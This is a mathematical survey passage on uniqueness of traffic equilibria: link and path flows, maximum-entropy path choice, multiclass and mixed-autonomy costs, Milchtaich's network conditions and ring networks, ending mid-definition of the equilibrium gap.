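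Strict increase on every link is more than uniqueness requires. In the Wheatstone network only e1 and e4 have costs that depend on traffic. The flows on e1 and e4 are therefore the same in all equilibria. Since x₁ = f₁ + f₃, x₄ = f₂ + f₃ and the three path flows add up to d, we can solve for the rest:

f₁ = d − x₄, f₂ = d − x₁, f₃ = x₁ + x₄ − d.

Two strictly increasing costs out of five make the complete path flow unique at every demand.

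If equilibrium link flows are unique, traffic should return to exactly its old pattern after a bridge closes and reopens, with everything else unchanged. According to the textbook, however, observers have found some "stickiness", with some drivers staying on the routes they took up during the closure. Perhaps drivers do not bother to switch for a small saving. *Boundedly rational user equilibrium* allows for this by letting a used path cost up to a fixed tolerance more than the cheapest path.

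This small change removes essential uniqueness. In the textbook's example, 30 vehicles choose between a road that always takes 50 minutes and one that takes 45 minutes plus one for each vehicle on it. The only Wardrop equilibrium has 25 vehicles on the first road and 5 on the second. If drivers tolerate a difference of two minutes, the first road can carry from 23 to 27 vehicles. The second road then takes between 48 and 52 minutes, and total travel time ranges from 1,494 to 1,514 vehicle-minutes, compared with 1,500 at the Wardrop equilibrium. In larger networks, the set of such flows is in general not convex.

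### The whole set of equilibria

One equilibrium is enough to describe all the others. Let x∗ be an equilibrium link flow with costs c∗, and let costs be separable and nondecreasing. A feasible link flow x is an equilibrium if and only if

c(x) = c∗ and c∗ · x = c∗ · x∗.

Suppose first that x is an equilibrium. We have just shown that c(x) = c∗. The inequality at x∗ gives c∗ · x ≥ c∗ · x∗, and the inequality at x gives the reverse, so the two totals are equal. Now suppose that x meets both conditions. For every feasible y,

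c(x) · (y − x) = c∗ · y − c∗ · x∗ ≥ 0,

so x satisfies the variational inequality.

The condition on the totals means that all the traffic in x is on paths that are cheapest at the fixed costs c∗.

Verbree and Cherukuri omit this condition. They state, for a single OD pair and straight-line costs that may be constant, that a feasible flow is an equilibrium if and only if its link costs equal those of an equilibrium. On two parallel links with constant costs 1 and 2, every feasible flow has the cost vector (1, 2), including the flow that puts everyone on the link that costs 2, which is not an equilibrium. The statement is correct if every cost strictly increases with flow, since equal costs then mean equal flows. The conclusion they draw from it, that the set of equilibria is convex, still holds, because the missing condition is a linear equation in x and adding it keeps the set convex.

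The set of equilibrium link flows is convex if each cₐ is continuous and never falls. The flows at which cₐ equals c∗ₐ then form a closed interval. In the example with costs max(1, x₁) and 1, this interval is [0, 1] for the first link and the whole range for the second. The equilibrium set is the part of X that lies within all these intervals and satisfies c∗ · x = c∗ · x∗. It is an intersection of convex sets, so any mixture of two equilibria is an equilibrium. Like X, it is bounded and has finitely many flat faces. The equilibrium path flows, which are the members of F that produce these link flows, also form a bounded convex set with finitely many flat faces.

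Convexity does not depend on separability. For any continuous monotone map, x solves the variational inequality exactly when

c(y) · (y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X.

Here the costs are those of the flow y, not x. *On Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities* calls a point with this property a Minty solution. In traffic terms, x is an equilibrium if, at the costs any other flow y creates, x would have a total cost no higher than y's. In the Wheatstone network at demand 3/2, the flow (3/4, 3/4, 0) has a total cost of 21/8. At the path costs this flow creates, the equilibrium (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) would have a total cost of 5/2.

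Every solution is a Minty solution because monotonicity gives c(y) · (y − x) ≥ c(x) · (y − x) ≥ 0. For the converse, let x be a Minty solution and apply its condition to the point x + t(y − x), a fraction t of the way from x to y. Dividing by t leaves

c(x + t(y − x)) · (y − x) ≥ 0,

and as t shrinks to zero, continuity turns this into the variational inequality at x. For each fixed y, the Minty condition is a linear inequality in x, so the solutions form an intersection of half-spaces with X, which is convex. *Lagrange Multipliers, (Exact) Regularization and Error Bounds for Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2014) recalls this as a basic fact about monotone maps. Monotonicity is essential. The two roads with costs 1 + x₁ + 3x₂ and 1 + x₂ + 3x₁ have the equilibria (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1) and none in between.

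### Same link flows, different path flows

Now merge the two middle nodes of the Wheatstone network into a single node M, so that the crossing disappears. Drivers choose between e1 (cost x) and e3 (cost 1) to get to M, and then between e2 (cost 1) and e4 (cost x) to reach the destination. With a demand of 2, every link carries one unit and costs 1 at equilibrium, and these link flows are unique. There are now four paths, and for any t from 0 to 1 the path flows

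(1 − t, 1 − t, t, t) on (e1, e2), (e3, e4), (e1, e4) and (e3, e2)

produce exactly those link flows. All four paths cost 2. If t = 0, everyone who arrives at M on e1 leaves on e2. If t = 1, everyone who arrives on e1 leaves on e4. Traffic counts on all four links could not tell the two cases apart.

The textbook's example has the same structure, with 60 vehicles. The path flows (20, 10, 20, 10) and (30, 0, 10, 20) give the same link flows, and so does any mixture of the two. B is strictly convex in the link flows of such a network but not in its path flows, since it is constant along these mixtures.

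This is possible because the shift z = (1, 1, −1, −1) adds traffic to two paths and removes it from two others without changing any link flow. In general, if the link flows are fixed, path flows can change only by a shift z with Δz = 0 whose entries sum to zero within each OD pair. Suppose the equilibrium link flow is unique, and let U be the set of paths that carry traffic in at least one equilibrium. Then the equilibrium path flow is unique if and only if z = 0 is the only such shift that changes traffic only on paths in U.

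If f and g are two different equilibrium path flows, then f − g is a nonzero shift of this kind. Conversely, suppose there is a nonzero shift z within U. Because the equilibrium set is convex, averaging suitable equilibria gives one, f, that uses every path in U. Then f + εz is also an equilibrium for small ε, since it has the same link flows and no negative entries. To test for uniqueness, we can add to Δ a row for each OD pair, with a 1 for each of its paths and a 0 elsewhere. The equilibrium path flow is unique exactly when the columns for the paths in U are linearly independent, that is, when the rank of this part of the matrix equals the number of paths in U. Checking only the paths that one equilibrium uses is not enough. For example, at t = 0 the merged network uses two paths that share no link, so their columns are independent, but other equilibria exist.

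Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2009), in *Balancing Traffic in Networks*, apply the idea to all available paths. They call the number of independent shifts the network's *redundancy* and show that the dimension of the equilibrium set is at most the redundancy, with equality if some equilibrium uses every path. The redundancy is 0 for the Wheatstone network and 1 for the merged one.

They also give a lower bound on the redundancy. If every OD pair has at least two paths, the redundancy is at least the number of OD pairs minus the number of links, because each pair contributes at least one independent way of shifting its traffic and the link flow has only one entry per link. For the Santiago network, with about 29,000 OD pairs and 7,636 links, the bound would be more than 21,000. This does not prove that the equilibrium has that much freedom, because the costs of most available paths are too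 high for them to be in U.

The paper's condition for a network with positive redundancy to have a unique equilibrium path flow is too strict. It requires that the equilibrium link flow come only from a path flow that puts each OD pair on a single path. In the merged network with demand 2, suppose that e3 costs 3 + x and the other three links cost x. Everyone takes e1, which costs 2, and then half take e2 and half take e4. This is the only equilibrium, although the OD pair uses two paths.

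Some authors have assumed more uniqueness than there is. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas criticize two papers on how drivers learn, from 2001 and 2004, for presuming a single equilibrium whenever costs strictly increase. Transport researchers already knew this was wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Day-to-Day Dynamical Approach to the Most Likely User Equilibrium Problem*, credit Dafermos's 1980 paper with showing that the link flow is unique and the path flows form a polyhedron. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, repeat the mistake by claiming that link flows determine path flows in every network without cycles. They argue that the columns of any two paths differ, and conclude that all the columns are independent. The merged network has no cycles and its four columns all differ, but the first two have the same sum as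 the last two. The proof also uses a theorem that counts paths with no link in common as if it counted all paths. The merged network has four paths, of which at most two have no link in common.

### Choosing one path flow

Link flows are enough to calculate total travel time, vehicle-miles and the traffic past a school. The textbook lists other uses that require path flows, such as finding out which neighbourhoods use a new road and who gains or loses from it. Emissions on a link also depend on how far its vehicles have already travelled, because engines pollute more at the start of a trip. Pavement wear grows roughly with the fourth power of vehicle weight, and the share of heavy vehicles on a link depends on where its traffic comes from and where it is going.

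Li and colleagues report that it used to be normal practice for planners to take whichever path flow their software produced. This arbitrary choice is hard to justify, and it may change disproportionately when the inputs change slightly, which makes comparisons between a plan and its alternatives unreliable.

The usual way to choose among equilibrium path flows is to take the one that drivers could produce in the largest number of ways. The textbook gives an example with two OD pairs, where 40 vehicles travel from A to F and 120 from B to E. All of them cross a middle section with two parallel links. At equilibrium the top link carries 40 vehicles and the bottom link 120, but the numbers of A–F and B–E vehicles on each link are not unique.

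| A–F on top link | A–F on bottom link | B–E on top link | B–E on bottom link | Ways to assign the drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 | about 10³² |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 90 | about 10³⁷ |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 | about 4 × 10³³ |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 1 |

The last column counts the ways to choose which individual drivers take the top link. The solution that keeps the two groups apart can arise in only one way. The solution that can arise in the most ways splits each group in the ratio 1 to 3, the same as the link flows.

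For large numbers of drivers, the logarithm of the number of ways is close to the *entropy* of the path flow,

−Σₚ fₚ log(fₚ/dₖ),

where dₖ is the demand of the OD pair to which path p belongs. Entropy is strictly concave and the equilibrium path flows form a compact convex set, so exactly one of them has maximum entropy. It uses every path in U, because the slope of the entropy becomes infinite as a flow approaches zero, and a little traffic on an empty path would therefore raise it.

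At the maximum, no shift z can raise the entropy. Differentiating in the direction z, and using the fact that the entries of z add up to zero for each OD pair, gives

Σₚ zₚ log fₚ = 0.

For the merged network this means f₁f₂ = f₃f₄, so t = 1/2 and each path carries half a unit. Equivalently, f₁/f₃ = f₄/f₂, so drivers who arrive at M on e1 divide between e2 and e4 in the same ratio as those who arrive on e3. In general, *proportionality* means that travellers who face the same choice between two segments divide in the same way, whatever their origin and destination. Maximum entropy implies proportionality, but the converse can fail because in larger networks some shifts involve more than one pair of segments.

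In practice the difference is small. According to the textbook, more than 93 million paths tie for minimal cost at equilibrium in a model of the Chicago region. The link flows and demands leave over 90 million degrees of freedom in the path flows, and proportionality reduces them to 91. Li and colleagues point out an exception with three parallel routes, whose constant costs are 1, 1 and 2, so the link flow is not unique. Any shift of flow between routes changes the link flows, so the condition on z excludes nothing, but only the even split between the first two routes has maximum entropy.

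Counting arrangements assumes that they are equally likely. Qiao and Sun (2026), in *Conditional Stochastic User Equilibrium as a Gibbs Distribution*, derive this from a model in which a finite number of travellers choose routes by the *logit* rule. Under this rule, the probability of choosing a route is proportional to exp(−θ · cost), where the cost depends on everyone else's routes and θ measures how precisely travellers respond to cost. In the long run, the probability of a list of who takes which route is proportional to exp(−θΦ), where Φ is a version of the Beckmann function for whole vehicles. Φ depends only on the link flows, so lists with the same link flows are equally likely. Among path flows with the same link flows, a path flow is therefore more likely the more lists produce it. The result requires all travellers to have the same θ.

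The logit rule also leads to maximum entropy in the fluid model. According to the textbook, a logit equilibrium minimises θB + Σ fₚ log fₚ. Let g be the Wardrop equilibrium with maximum entropy. Since g minimises B, the logit equilibrium has at least as high a B, so it must also have at least as much entropy, or g would give the function a lower value. Its B exceeds that of g by at most the difference in entropy divided by θ, which vanishes as θ grows. The limiting flow is therefore a Wardrop equilibrium with at least as much entropy as g, and g is the only such equilibrium. Li and colleagues object that this argument requires travellers' errors to shrink to zero, and that nobody has explained why they should.

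Their own model does not need this assumption. Each traveller keeps a running total of each route's cost and applies the logit rule to these totals, with a fixed θ. A shift z changes no link flow, so each day's costs add zero to the sum of the running totals weighted by z. That sum therefore never changes, and neither does the sum of the log route shares weighted by z. If travellers start with no information and choose all routes equally often, the second sum starts at zero and stays there, so the process converges to the equilibrium with maximum entropy.

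If drivers start with preferences, the process may converge to a different equilibrium. In the merged network, suppose the initial path shares are 45%, 30%, 10% and 15%. The product of the first two is nine times the product of the last two, and this ratio stays constant. The limiting path flows have the form (1 − t, 1 − t, t, t), so (1 − t)² = 9t², which gives t = 1/4 and path flows (3/4, 3/4, 1/4, 1/4). The link flows are the same as before, but the path flows depend on the drivers' initial preferences. Maximum entropy is therefore a good guess only if drivers had no early habits that favoured particular combinations of links. Li and colleagues prove that the process still reaches the maximum-entropy equilibrium if all travellers base their preferences on the same opinions about individual links.

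There is little evidence on whether drivers' route choices match the most-likely-flow principle, and the textbook reports almost no research that tests it directly. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study of a large set of taxi journeys that found proportionality held approximately. This gives the principle some support, but taxi drivers know a city better than most drivers, and two commuters from different suburbs may have quite different ideas of the roads they share.

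## What fails when links affect each other or users differ?

When costs are separable and never fall as traffic grows, each link has the same cost in every equilibrium. If a link's cost depends on traffic on other links, equilibria can differ in their costs as well as their flows, even if the cost map is monotone.

### A monotone map with a range of equilibrium costs

Suppose one unit of A-users has only one road to its destination, while one unit of B-users chooses between two other roads, link 1 and link 2. The A-users' road costs 1 + x₁, where x₁ is the traffic on link 1. Link 1 costs 3 − x_A, where x_A is the traffic on the A-users' road, and link 2 always costs 2.

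The A-users have no alternative, so x_A = 1 and link 1 has cost 2 for the B-users, the same as link 2. Every split of the B-users is therefore an equilibrium. Each A-user's travel cost is 1 if all the B-users take link 2, and 2 if they all take link 1. The total travel cost ranges from 3 to 4.

The cost map is monotone, because for any two flows x and y

(c(x) − c(y)) · (x − y) = (x₁ − y₁)(x_A − y_A) − (x_A − y_A)(x₁ − y₁) = 0.

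It is unusual for a road's cost to fall as another road fills, but the range of costs does not depend on this. Every feasible flow has x_A = 1, so giving link 1 a constant cost of 2 would not change the equilibria. The term −x_A makes the map monotone for all pairs of flows, including flows that do not meet the demands.

The uniqueness proof for separable costs fails here at its last step, which infers equal costs on a link from equal flows. The A-users' road carries one unit in every equilibrium, but its cost also depends on what the B-users do.

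### Two conditions that restore uniqueness

If the cost map is strictly monotone, there is only one equilibrium link flow, even when a link's cost depends on the flow on other links. But equilibrium costs can be unique without strict monotonicity. For example, two parallel links with constant costs have a cost map that is not strictly monotone. Moving traffic between them changes no cost, so the inner product of the change in costs and the change in flows is zero.

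*Co-coercivity* is a condition on costs rather than flows. A cost map is co-coercive if there is a number α > 0 such that

(c(x) − c(y)) · (x − y) ≥ α · |c(x) − c(y)|² for all x and y.

If x and y are both equilibria, adding their variational inequalities shows that the left side is at most zero. Both sides must then be zero, so c(x) = c(y), although x and y may differ. In the example with A-users and B-users, the left side is always zero, but the right side is positive whenever x₁ and y₁ differ, so no α satisfies the inequality.

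Separable costs are co-coercive if they never fall as traffic rises and their slopes are at most some number L. On each link the change in cost is then at most L times the change in flow, so α = 1/L satisfies the definition. A strongly monotone cost map is also co-coercive if costs change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in flow.

Unlike strict monotonicity, co-coercivity passes from link costs to path costs, because path costs change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in link costs. Traffic problems formulated in routes also often lack strong monotonicity, so *Solving non-additive traffic assignment problems* (2004) extends a solution method from strongly monotone to co-coercive problems and applies it to route costs that are not sums of link costs.

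Linear costs show why separable costs behave better than monotone costs in general. They have the form c(x) = Mx + θ, where the matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped. Monotonicity constrains only the product z · Mz, where z is a change of flow. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing to this product, so monotonicity places no limit on that part. In the example, M is entirely antisymmetric, with an entry of 1 for the effect of link 1 on the A-users' road and −1 for the reverse effect.

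Suppose M is symmetric and the map is monotone. If a change of flow z satisfies z · Mz = 0, then z minimises the convex function x · Mx, so the gradient at z, 2Mz, is zero. The change therefore leaves all costs unchanged. Separable costs are the simplest symmetric case.

The same holds for nonlinear costs whose Beckmann function B is convex on the whole space. Let x and y be two equilibria. Then B(x) = B(y). The variational inequality gives c(x) · (y − x) ≥ 0, and convexity gives c(x) · (y − x) ≤ B(y) − B(x) = 0, so c(x) · (y − x) = 0. The tangent to B at x therefore touches the graph of B at y. Since the graph lies on or above this tangent everywhere, the two have the same gradient at y, which means that c(y) = c(x).

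Neither strict monotonicity nor co-coercivity is necessary for uniqueness. Suppose a main road and a side street meet at a junction, each with a bypass, and cost 1 + m and 1 + s + 2m, where m and s are their traffic. Adding a little traffic to the main road and removing the same amount from the side street raises both costs equally. The inner product of the changes in traffic and cost is then zero although the costs change, so both conditions fail. But the main road's traffic does not depend on the side street, and once it is fixed, the side street's cost rises with its own traffic, so m = s = 1/2 is the only equilibrium. If main-road traffic delayed the side street enough, the map would be non-monotone, but there would still be only one equilibrium.

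### Tolls, delays and classes of user

Dafermos designed her 1980 model for interactions between links and also between different modes of transport on the same link. One formulation covers both. If cars and lorries share a road, we can give each class its own copy of the road and let the cost of each copy depend on the traffic on both. Let xⁱ be the link flow of class i and cⁱ the link costs that class i pays. The class flows form an equilibrium if

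Σᵢ cⁱ(x) · (yⁱ − xⁱ) ≥ 0 for all feasible class flows y.

Bakaryan, Aoun and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Hessian–Riemannian flow for multi-population wardrop equilibrium*, show that this is equivalent to one inequality for each class, with the flows of the other classes fixed. The equivalence holds because the flows open to one class do not depend on what the others choose. Multiplying all the costs of one class by a positive number therefore leaves the equilibria unchanged.

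Tolls are harmless. Suppose that all classes take the same time tₐ(xₐ) on link a, which depends on the total traffic xₐ, and that class i has an additional constant cost τⁱₐ. For a toll, this constant is the number of minutes that a driver of class i would give up to avoid paying it. The function

Σₐ ∫₀^{xₐ} tₐ(s) ds + Σᵢ Σₐ τⁱₐ xⁱₐ

has as its derivative with respect to xⁱₐ exactly what class i pays on link a, so it is a Beckmann function. Milchtaich (2005), in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, states the consequence: if the users' costs strictly increase with traffic and differ only by constants, all equilibria have the same link flows, and each user pays the same in all of them.

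For example, suppose Knight's narrow road takes 10 + x minutes when x hundred drivers use it per hour, his broad road takes 20 minutes, and 1,500 drivers travel per hour. The narrow road has a toll, which 500 of the drivers would give up 2 minutes to avoid and the rest 6 minutes. At equilibrium the 500 take the narrow road, where time and toll together amount to 15 + 2 = 17 minutes for them. The others take the broad road, because the narrow one would amount to 15 + 6 = 21 minutes.

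Differences in how much classes dislike delay are also harmless if the ratio is the same on every link. If one class weighs a minute of delay twice as heavily as another, we can halve the first class's costs, and the two classes' costs then differ only by constants.

The result fails if the ratio varies from link to link. Suppose that one more vehicle on a link raises the cost of class 1 by s and that of class 2 by s′. If the flows of the two classes on the link change by u and v, and the cost functions are linear, the link's contribution to the product is

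(u + v) · (su + s′v).

Whenever s and s′ differ, some changes u and v make this negative. For example, with s = 1 and s′ = 3, u = 2 and v = −1 give −1. Scaling the costs of one class can make s and s′ equal on every link only if the ratio s/s′ is the same on all links. Otherwise the map is not monotone, and a Beckmann function generally does not exist.

A similar problem arises when vehicles experience the same delay but cause different amounts of it. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2018) considers autonomous cars that take up less of the road because they can follow other vehicles closely. In its example, the delay is 3h + a on road 1 and 3h + 2a on road 2, where h and a are the numbers of human-driven and autonomous cars on the road. The paper shows that the map is not monotone with 2 units of human drivers and 3 of autonomous cars. Moving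 all the human drivers from road 1 to road 2 and all the autonomous cars the other way lowers the delay on road 1 from 6 to 3, although its total traffic rises from 2 to 3, and leaves the delay on road 2 at 6.

The equilibrium travel time is then not unique. If the two roads take equally long when empty, their delays are equal whenever the flows on road 1 satisfy 2h + a = 4. The delay is then h + 4, which is 4.5 if all the autonomous cars take road 1 and 6 if they all take road 2. An autonomous car saves more space on road 1, but its passengers gain nothing from choosing it when the delays are equal.

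If an autonomous car counted for the same fraction of a human-driven one on every road, we could measure traffic in standard cars and the theory for a single class would apply. In Milchtaich's model, for example, a bus may count as two cars as long as it does so on every road. Lazar and colleagues also report a condition, due to Farokhi and others, that is necessary and sufficient for a function like Beckmann's to exist with two types of user. It is weaker than full symmetry, but costs with mixed human and autonomous traffic generally violate it too. Suitable tolls can make them satisfy it.

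Bakaryan and colleagues show that the general existence and uniqueness theorems carry over to several classes of users, but the uniqueness theorem now requires the map to be strictly monotone in the class flows. This condition fails when costs depend only on total traffic, because two classes can then swap equal amounts of traffic between two routes without changing any cost. The theorem therefore requires costs that depend on which classes are using the road.

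One of their examples has such costs. On a road with j cars and l lorries, the cost is j + l for a car and j/2 + 3l/2 for a lorry, so each kind of vehicle delays its own kind more than the other. The product for changes of u in cars and v in lorries is u² + (3/2)uv + (3/2)v², which is positive unless both changes are zero. If both costs were j/2 + l, so that each vehicle delayed both kinds equally, the product would be (u + v)(u/2 + v), which can be negative.

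### Networks that guarantee uniqueness for one OD pair

Milchtaich asks which networks have a unique equilibrium link flow for any cost functions that strictly increase with traffic, even when these functions differ between users. He calls this the *uniqueness property*.

Strictly increasing costs matter more when users differ than when they are identical. Suppose that two units of traffic have a constant cost of 1 on either of two parallel roads, and a third unit has a cost equal to the total traffic on its road. If the two constant-cost units both take the first road, the third unit takes the second and has a cost of 1. If they divide equally between the roads, so does the third unit, and its cost is 3/2. As with the A-users and B-users, a choice that makes no difference to one group changes the cost of another.

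When costs are strictly increasing, all equilibria on parallel links have the same link flows, even if users have different cost functions. Suppose two equilibria had different flows. Some links would carry more traffic in the second than in the first, so some user must have switched to one of these links, b, from a link a whose traffic did not grow. For this user, link a cost no more than link b in the first equilibrium. In the second, b costs more than before and a costs no more than before. The user would therefore be better off on a, so the second flow cannot be an equilibrium.

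The argument fails when routes overlap, because a route can gain traffic on one link and lose it on another. Milchtaich gives an example with two direct roads, e1 and e3, and a road e5 in series with two parallel roads, e2 and e4. For class I, the cost of e1 is 3.1 + x and the cost of e2 is 8x. For class II, the cost of e2 is x and the cost of e3 is 0.5 + x. For class III, the cost of e3 is 8x and the cost of e4 is 2.1 + x. The cost of e5 is x for every class. All other costs are prohibitive, so each class has only two routes.

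| Class | Share of users | First equilibrium | Second equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4/13 | e1, cost 3.41 | e2 and e5, cost 3.08 |
| II | 5/13 | e2 and e5, cost 0.77 | e3, cost 0.88 |
| III | 4/13 | e3, cost 2.46 | e4 and e5, cost 3.02 |

Class II is barely sensitive to congestion. When it uses e2, that road becomes too costly for class I, and when it uses e3, that road becomes too costly for class III. In both equilibria, every user would have a strictly higher cost on their other route, so small changes in the costs do not remove either equilibrium.

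In another of his examples, one equilibrium is worse for everyone than another. Two roads lead to a middle node, two lead on from it, and a direct road costs every user 6x when its flow is x. Class I has 3/7 of the users, and classes II and III have 2/7 each. Each class can take the direct road or one route through the middle. Class I's middle route shares one road with class II's and the other with class III's, while the routes of classes II and III have no road in common. If class I takes the direct road and the other two go through the middle, everyone's cost is 18/7. If class I goes through the middle and the other two take the direct road, everyone's cost is 24/7, because class I then crowds a road on each of the other classes' middle routes. Mixtures of the two are also equilibria. All these equilibria exist together only because a constant in class I's cost equals 6/7. A slightly larger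 constant leaves only the better equilibrium, and a slightly smaller one leaves only the worse. A tiny improvement to one road for one class can therefore raise everyone's cost by up to a third.

Milchtaich proved that a network with one OD pair has the uniqueness property if and only if it is *nearly parallel* or consists of nearly parallel networks in series. A network is nearly parallel if it has a single route, or two routes with no common link or intermediate node, or two such routes plus one or more parallel paths that all join the same two points. The theorem assumes two-way links, with a prohibitive cost in any direction that users cannot take. It does not hold if the network itself fixes the directions, because some one-way networks outside this class also have the property.

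The Wheatstone network is nearly parallel, since the crossing joins two separate routes. Its equilibrium flow is therefore unique even when users differ, provided all costs strictly increase. Adding a direct road from O to D removes this guarantee. Every network without the guarantee contains, in a precise sense, one of four small networks, including those in the two examples above.

In networks with the property, the mix of classes on each link is also unique, except for special combinations of cost functions. In networks without it, some costs lead to several equilibrium flows, though the costs in a particular city may not. Shimkin points out in *A Survey of Uniqueness Results for Selfish Routing* that the theorems about networks allow any costs and so cover few networks, while the known conditions on costs don't take the shape of the network into account. He hopes for results that combine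 the two.

The survey also reports that the same class of networks guarantees uniqueness for finitely many players who can each split their traffic, if their costs are also convex. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2026) proves uniqueness for such players without requiring a network, if each player's options form a polymatroid, a structure that generalises dividing a load over parallel links.

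### Several OD pairs and the ring

With several OD pairs, we can join all the origins to one artificial origin and all the destinations to one artificial destination, and give each user a prohibitive cost on the links that belong to other pairs. If the larger network has the uniqueness property, so does the original. Milchtaich notes that the converse is false, so this test misses some networks that have the property.

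Meunier and Pradeau (2012), in *The uniqueness property for networks with several origin-destination pairs*, consider a ring road with traffic in both directions, where each user has two routes, clockwise and anticlockwise. They show that the ring has the uniqueness property if and only if each stretch of road, in each direction, belongs to at most two routes.

To see why two routes are harmless, suppose there are two equilibria with different flows, and that more users of some OD pair go clockwise in the second. At least one of them must have switched to clockwise. Because costs strictly increase with traffic, that user would switch only if some stretch of the clockwise route lost traffic, some stretch of the anticlockwise route gained traffic, or traffic stayed the same on both routes. In the first two cases, the pair's own shift changed traffic on that stretch in the opposite direction,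 so the one other pair that uses the stretch must have shifted anticlockwise by a larger amount. The same argument then requires a third pair with a still larger shift, and so on without end. This is impossible with finitely many pairs, so traffic must have stayed the same on both routes.

When three routes share a stretch of the ring, Meunier and Pradeau construct straight-line cost functions for three classes of users that lead to two different equilibrium flows. For example, suppose drivers leave an airport on the ring for three towns, also on the ring. Uniqueness can fail because all three clockwise routes use the first clockwise stretch, but it cannot fail if there are only two towns.

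An earlier version, *Uniqueness of equilibrium on rings* (2012), concludes that uniqueness is always guaranteed with two or fewer OD pairs and never with more than four. With two or fewer, no stretch can belong to more than two routes. With more than four, at least three pairs must use each stretch in the same direction, because every pair uses it in exactly one of the two directions.

The number of rings with the property is therefore limited, and Meunier and Pradeau list them. If we add an arrow from origin to destination for each OD pair, the ring has the property exactly when the resulting graph is a *minor* of one of nine graphs. This means that we can obtain it from one of the nine by deleting and contracting links, ignoring intermediate nodes that only divide a link in two. The device with an artificial origin and destination works only for the smallest of the nine.

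The theorem also applies to larger networks, because a network lacks the property if it contains, as a minor, a ring that lacks it. Another generalisation does not involve a ring. If each user has exactly two options, one in each of two separate sets of resources, and no resource belongs to three different options, the equilibrium flow is unique.

### Recent models

Colombo, Giuzzi and Marcellini (2024), in *Nash Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Multiple Populations and Origins–Destinations*, prove that an equilibrium exists for several populations whose costs may become infinite when a road is full. They require only that costs be continuous, rising to infinity without a jump. The proof uses Brouwer's theorem, but the equilibrium may have infinite costs. For example, if the only road between an origin and a destination has too little capacity for its demand, everyone on it has an infinite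 cost and no other route.

In one example, two populations, each with one unit of traffic, have separate highways and share a central road. A journey by the central road takes 2 + z/(1 − z), where z is the total traffic on it, and a journey by highway takes 2 plus the traffic on that highway. At equilibrium, 0.22 of each population uses the central road and everyone's journey takes 2.78. If roadworks add a delay of 0.5 to the first population's highway, half of that population takes the central road and the second population stops using it. Everyone's journey then takes 3, although the second population's highway has not changed.

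To prove uniqueness in their examples, Colombo and colleagues claim that for any two equilibria, if you multiply the change in a population's traffic on each route by the change in the route's cost, the products sum to zero over the routes. This is too strong, because the variational inequality implies only that the sum is at most zero. Suppose two populations of one unit each share two identical roads, and each user's cost on a road is the traffic of their own population there plus three times that of the other. Both ways of putting the populations on separate roads are equilibria. Between these two equilibria, the costs of the two roads for the first population change from (1, 3) to (3, 1), and the sum is −4.

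The example with the central road is still correct, because both populations have the same cost on the shared road, so a convex Beckmann function exists. An appendix also proves uniqueness in general under stronger assumptions: each route of a population must contain a road that the population's other routes don't use, and the derivatives of the costs must satisfy a positivity condition.

In the priority-lane model of Li and colleagues, each link offers a free regular service and a priority service with a fee ω. Priority users go first and regular users wait for them. A driver who crosses a link after z others has a delay of az + b. If v drivers choose priority and r do not, the average costs are

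av/2 + b + ω for priority, and av + ar/2 + b for regular service.

If the total traffic is below 2ω/a, everyone chooses the regular service. Above this threshold, everyone pays for priority. The average delay is the same as without priority, but each driver also pays the fee, so the cost per driver jumps by ω. At exactly 2ω/a, any division between the services is an equilibrium, with a cost between b + ω and b + 2ω.

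The cost of a link is therefore a discontinuous function of its traffic, and at the threshold it can take more than one value. Li and colleagues show that the total flows still satisfy a variational inequality if we use the equilibrium cost at the threshold. Two equilibria may have different costs there, but the cost never falls as traffic grows. Adding the inequalities for the two equilibria then shows, as for separable costs, that every link with a > 0 carries the same total traffic in both. The average delay on each link and the total delay are therefore unique.

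The uniqueness result covers travel times but not drivers' full costs, including fees, which may still differ between equilibria. For example, if a single link has a demand of exactly 2ω/a and b = 0, each driver's full cost is ω if they all choose the regular service and 2ω if they all choose priority, although the average delay is ω in both cases.

*Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* studies autonomous cars that take up as much road as other cars but choose their routes to minimise everyone's total travel time. Human drivers choose routes by the travel time tₐ(xₐ) on each link, while autonomous cars use tₐ(xₐ) + xₐ · t′ₐ(xₐ), which includes the delay they cause to others. An equilibrium exists if travel times have continuous derivatives and never fall as traffic increases. Earlier work on such cars also required convex travel times and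 a single OD pair. If travel times are convex, the equilibria are the same whether the autonomous cars decide separately or a central controller directs the whole fleet.

The total traffic on each link is unique if travel times have the form tₐ = kₐxₐⁿ + bₐ, with kₐ > 0 and the same exponent n ≥ 1 on every link. The Bureau of Public Roads formula with its usual settings has this form. The division between human and autonomous traffic, however, need not be unique. For example, two identical parallel roads each carry half of the traffic, but any mix of the two kinds of car is possible.

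The paper notes that the cost map is not strictly monotone. In fact it is not even monotone, because the costs of the two classes have different slopes. But Milchtaich's result about constants explains why the total traffic is unique. The autonomous cars' cost on a link is (n + 1)kₐxₐⁿ + bₐ. Dividing it by n + 1 does not change their choices and gives kₐxₐⁿ + bₐ/(n + 1), which differs from the human drivers' cost only by a constant. This works only because n is the same on every link. If one road had an exponent of 1 and another an exponent of 4, the autonomous cars' cost would rise twice as fast as the human drivers' on the first road and five times as fast on the second, so no single scaling would make the two costs differ only by constants.

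## How is an equilibrium reached or computed, and how far is a given flow from one?

The existence proofs give no method for finding an equilibrium, and the repeated linear programmes for the Wheatstone network cycled. Any method needs a measure of distance from equilibrium, so that it can stop when the flow is close enough.

### The gap

For a feasible link flow x, let λₖ(x) be the minimal path cost of OD pair k at the costs c(x), whether or not x is an equilibrium. The *gap* is

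gap(x) = c(x) · x − Σₖ dₖλₖ(x),

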